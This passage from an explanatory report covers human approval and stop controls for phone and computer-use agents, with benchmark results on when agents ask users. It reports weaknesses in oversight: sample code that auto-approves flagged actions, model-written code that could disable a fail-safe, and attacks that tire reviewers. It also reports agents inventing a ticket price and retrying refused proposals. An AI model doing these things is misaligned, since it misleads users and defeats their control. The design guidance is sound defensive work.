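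Screenshots make the agent's taps easier to understand, especially for people who don't know shell commands. Most phone users understand a confirmation dialog for deleting a video, but they may not notice an asterisk at the end of a command.

Commands and on-screen buttons can both hide their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files, and attributes the problem in 31 of them to approval prompts that displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a button labelled "Continue" may place an order.

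| | Tap | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Readable without the screen | hardly at all | often, for a reviewer who knows the command |
| Readable with a screenshot | usually, if the button has a clear label | the screenshot adds little |
| What can stay hidden | what the app does after the tap | code in a script, the number of files affected |
| Decisions for a large job | many small ones | perhaps one large one |

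This comparison is based on what each record contains. Neither study gave reviewers the same tasks under both designs, so the results do not show which design helps people catch more errors.

### Who decides that an action needs approval

Approving every tap would take so much of the user's time that the agent would hardly be worth using. Products therefore select the actions that need a person's consent. In Google's tool, the process works like this:

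1. The model suggests an action and states its intent.
2. A safety system at Google may attach a decision to the action: allowed, requires confirmation, or blocked.
3. If the action requires confirmation, the developer's program shows the explanation to the user and waits.
4. If the user agrees, the program performs the action and returns an acknowledgement with the next screenshot.
5. If the user refuses, or if Google's system has blocked the action, the program should not perform it.

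In Google's example, a click comes with the explanation "Must check check-box". The user can't tell from those words whether checking the box accepts a contract or signs them up for a newsletter, so the program should also show the screen.

Google decides which kinds of action can trigger a request for the user's approval. Its seven categories include payments, messages, new accounts and legal agreements. The developer can switch some of them off, so the user decides only about the actions that remain. One sample disables the policy on changing data because the agent's job is to archive old log files.

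The developer's program also has to enforce the decision. The label arrives with the action, and a program that ignores it can perform the click anyway. Google's sample function for asking the user is a placeholder that prints the explanation and always returns "CONTINUE". If a developer leaves it unchanged, the program automatically approves every flagged action and reports an acknowledgement to Google, and an auditor reading the log later would find approvals that no person gave.

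When a person refuses an action in the sample, "TERMINATE" ends only the loop that works through the current reply. The outer loop then asks the model for its next action, so a developer who wants a refusal to end the run has to exit that loop too.

OpenAI's tool can raise "pending safety checks" on an action. The first sample in OpenAI's guide stops when one appears. In the guide, OpenAI tells developers to add a human approval function only if their application can handle such checks, but does not explain what triggers them.

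Developers can also attach their own check to every action, and the check can run without a person. In an exercise where the agent makes a visitor badge, OpenAI's *confirm* function accepts only the name Mira and a click on "Create badge". This automatic approval is safe because it permits so little. A function with the same name could approve every action and provide no protection.

### When to ask

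Google's sample instruction tells the model to fill in a form or write a message first, then ask for approval just before clicking a final button such as "Send". The user can then read the recipient and the text on the screen. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so the agent has to get approval before typing a card number. Some web pages send text to their servers as it is typed, so waiting until the Submit button to ask could be too late.

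The screen can change while the user is deciding whether to approve an action. A new message may push a list down, or a price may rise. Google therefore instructs the model to get the latest screen after a confirmation. The executor could also compare the new screenshot with the one the user approved, and ask for confirmation again if the button, the recipient or the price is different.

Some products have controls beyond approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmations, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, which OpenAI called "watch mode", and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs. Four of the twelve people in the first study by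 Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted something similar, because Magentic-UI's approval prompt only let them accept or reject its suggestion.

### Several actions under one approval

Sending several actions in one reply removes some of the points at which a person could intervene. Suppose an agent sends this batch while a messaging app shows a list of chats:

```
{"action": "tap", "x": 540, "y": 700}
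{"action": "type", "text": "The door code is 4471"}
{"action": "tap", "x": 990, "y": 2250}
```

Suppose an agent asks its supervisor to approve a batch of actions that sends Anna a door code. The first tap should open the chat with Anna, and the last one presses Send. If a new message has just moved another chat to Anna's place in the list, the code goes to someone else. The only screenshot available when the supervisor approves the batch is the list of chats. If the agent took one action per step, the supervisor would see the name at the top of the chat before the agent sent anything.

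Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a model that combines actions in this way. On two desktop benchmarks, about 40% of its actions were part of a batch, and the average batch contained 3.1 actions. At those rates, the model takes about 27 of every 100 actions without first receiving a new screenshot. On OSWorld-v2, the benchmark with the longer tasks, about a fifth of the batches mixed screen actions with shell commands, so a single approval could cover a few clicks and a script.

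The executor can restore the missing control points by performing the batched actions one at a time, taking a screenshot after each, and pausing before any that needs approval. If the person refuses an action, the executor should discard the rest of the batch, because the later actions assume that the refused one has happened. This keeps most of the speed of batching for harmless actions. But the executor has to recognise which actions are dangerous, and for a tap it needs the name of the element as well as the coordinates.

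### Actions that hand control to the user

A hand-over action lets the model decide when to involve the user, instead of leaving that decision to a safety system or a developer's rule. Qwen-UI-Agent's list has a single action for this, *ask_user*, which the model can use to request missing information or to get consent before a payment. In the earlier example with two contacts named Anna, the agent could ask which one the user means.

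The executor pauses the loop, shows the user the question and passes the answer back to the model. For some steps, such as a captcha, the user takes over the phone instead. The agent then continues from the screen the user left, so it needs a new screenshot before its next tap.

Google shows developers how to add a similar action, *yield_to_user*, with a required field for the reason. BlueLM-GUI has separate actions for clarifying a request and for calling the user. Separate actions help because the executor can't easily require a fingerprint for the payment alone if "Which Anna?" and "May I pay $40?" both arrive as free text in one action.

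The model may also fail to use the action. Qwen-UI-Agent's developers list six recurring errors, one of which is neglecting rare but critical actions such as *ask_user* in favour of common ones such as *click*. They added a stage of training on examples of these errors, with a reward that penalises incorrect sensitive actions. The finished model completed 92.2% of the tasks in a test on real phones, where some requests lacked necessary information. That rate does not distinguish well-timed questions from unnecessary ones.

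### Do agents ask at the right time?

Wu, Qu and colleagues (*VeriOS*, 2025) tested this on single screenshots. They collected 622 of them from phones, tablets, desktops and web pages. In about 60%, the agent should ask the user before continuing. Experts labelled each screenshot as normal or as showing one of four problems: an abnormal screen, a sensitive action, missing information, or several options that all fit the request.

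Existing agents named the type of situation correctly in 46.5% to 61.0% of cases. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 187 screenshots, 82 of them normal, so an agent that always answered "normal" would have scored 43.9%, only slightly below some of the agents tested.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own agent to recognise these situations, ask a question and use the answer. The table compares how often its larger version chose the correct action with the best result among 13 other models in each row:

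| Situation | Best of 13 other models | VeriOS-Agent, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Several suitable options | 23.8% | 47.6% |
| Missing information | 21.4% | 73.2% |
| Abnormal screen, such as a pop-up | 59.1% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive action | 81.5% | 94.1% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 70.1% |

The other models did worst where the right action depends on something only the user knows and an agent that doesn't ask has to guess. On normal screens, the trained agent did about as well as the best of the others, so its advantage did not come from asking all the time.

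A smaller version of the agent identified the situation correctly in 80.2% of cases but took the right action on only about 48% of normal screens, so knowing when to ask is a separate skill from knowing what to do. The test set contains only about 14 cases of missing information and comes from the same collection of screenshots that the trained agent learned from. The other models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

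*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out whole tasks on an emulated phone. The agent gets thirteen actions, including *ask_user*, and a record of the user's past activity on the phone. GPT-4o plays the user, using a preference profile that the agent cannot see.

The benchmark has 42 tasks with clear instructions, 86 that depend on the user's preferences (such as "order lunch for me today"), and 64 without any instruction. In the last group, the agent sees only the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must decide whether to act, propose something or do nothing.

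Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall result. It completed 94.4% of the easy tasks with clear instructions and 70.8% of the hard ones, but only 44.2% of the tasks that depended on preferences. On those preference tasks, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. Chen and colleagues attribute two thirds of its failures on them to insufficient clarification and only 4.2% to trouble operating the screen.

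Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but completed 32.6% of the easy and 27.9% of the hard preference tasks. Asking more often was not enough, because an agent also has to ask about the right thing and act on the answer.

In the tasks without an instruction, 60% of Claude's failures came from acting when it should have left the phone alone, and 20% came from wrongly doing nothing.

*KnowU-Bench* also measures whether agents drop a proposal after the user refuses it. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, dropped it in 83.3% of cases. A real person might refuse more forcefully than the user simulated by GPT-4o, but a "no" in reply to *ask_user* is still only text for the model to read. The refusal is binding only if the executor remembers the refused action and rejects it when the model tries again.

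### Stopping the agent from outside

The model's own stop action depends on the model's judgement, with the errors described earlier. A stop imposed by a person has to work even if the model would prefer to continue, so it belongs in the executor. When the user presses Stop, the executor should:

- refuse every further action, including the rest of a batch and any reply still on its way from the model;
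- end any script or command that is already running;
- release keys and mouse buttons that the agent is holding down;
- tell the user which action it performed last.

The third point matters for lists like Google's desktop actions, where pressing and releasing the mouse button are separate actions. Stopping the agent between the two could leave it in the middle of dragging a file.

Short screen actions make this stop simple, because the executor can check for it before each one. A script is harder to interrupt because it can delete hundreds of files without returning to the executor, which has to end the whole process to stop it. OpenAI's code-execution sample uses PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. Its fail-safe aborts the script when the pointer reaches a corner of the screen. The sample includes an instruction to keep the fail-safe enabled, but code written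 by the model could turn it off. A model limited to a fixed action vocabulary can't do this unless it can reach a terminal.

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. If the agent has tapped Send in a banking app, the payment may go through even if the user switches off the phone a second later. The user has to intervene before the tap, and a faster agent leaves less time to do so. GUI-PRISM, for example, takes less than a second on average to choose a phone action. A user who is only watching may not have time to read the screen and react, so the agent needs to pause before an irreversible action and wait for the user to answer.

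OpenAI's booking demo lets a person watch the browser, take control, hand control back or stop the run. While the person is in control, the executor must hold back the agent's actions, or both will be using the same mouse. For browsers rented from another company, OpenAI advises developers to set a time limit on the session and to close it even if the run fails.

Users often want to correct the agent and let it continue. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, a set of long web tasks in which the user changes the request partway through, sometimes several times in a row. Strong models still had difficulty handling these changes effectively and efficiently. Because the agent has already altered the website, it may have to undo some of its work before it can follow the new request.

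InterruptBench tests how the model responds to a message, but not a stop in the executor, which needs no response from the model. A cautious design would use both, halting the agent as soon as the user starts typing and then sending the model the new instruction with a current screenshot.

### Frequent approval and tired approval

If the executor asked permission before every tap, setting one alarm would take nine approvals, and 20 such tasks a day would take 180. Few people would read them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal, and that repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

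Some users turn off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files. These users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. The share of harmful actions that a person stops is

share stopped = share that triggers a prompt × share of those that the person rejects

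Suppose a system that requests approval for only some actions flags 80% of the harmful ones, and an attentive user rejects 90% of those, so that 72% of harmful actions are stopped. A system that requests approval for every action does better only if the user, after hundreds of prompts about harmless actions, still rejects more than 72% of the harmful ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, in a more detailed model, that it is safest to request approval for only some actions. Its results come from calculations on scored actions, not from observing people.

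User studies of computer-use agents show how much people miss even without constant prompts. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Leaving out runs that hit time limits or technical problems, these were the results:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to the cart | 1 of 9 |
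| Save all tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it made up an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

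The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was used with different tasks, so the formats may not account for the whole difference.

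Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. This is a problem when a supervisor approves one tap at a time, since every tap towards the wrong ticket price can look sensible. The supervisor also needs to see what the agent has assumed and what it failed to find.

The third study, which also had twelve participants, tested a new interface based on the checklist. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display can therefore make people trust a wrong result more. All three studies were small and mainly measured whether people could spot a wrong result. They do not show how many harmful taps a person would refuse during a run.

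A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A program that stops asking about actions a user always approves could therefore give the agent permanent permission for actions the user approved without paying attention.

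Attackers can also exploit tired users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to present a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary. This is another reason to show the user the actual screen and the name of the button, which the executor can record without relying on the model's description.

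Developers can reserve approval prompts for actions that are hard to reverse, so that an agent could set an alarm without asking but would need approval to send a message. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also indicate whether the user could recover from the action. The executor can check whether a file has a backup, but it may be unable to determine whether a tap in an unfamiliar app can be undone. The prompt should then tell the user that this is unknown.
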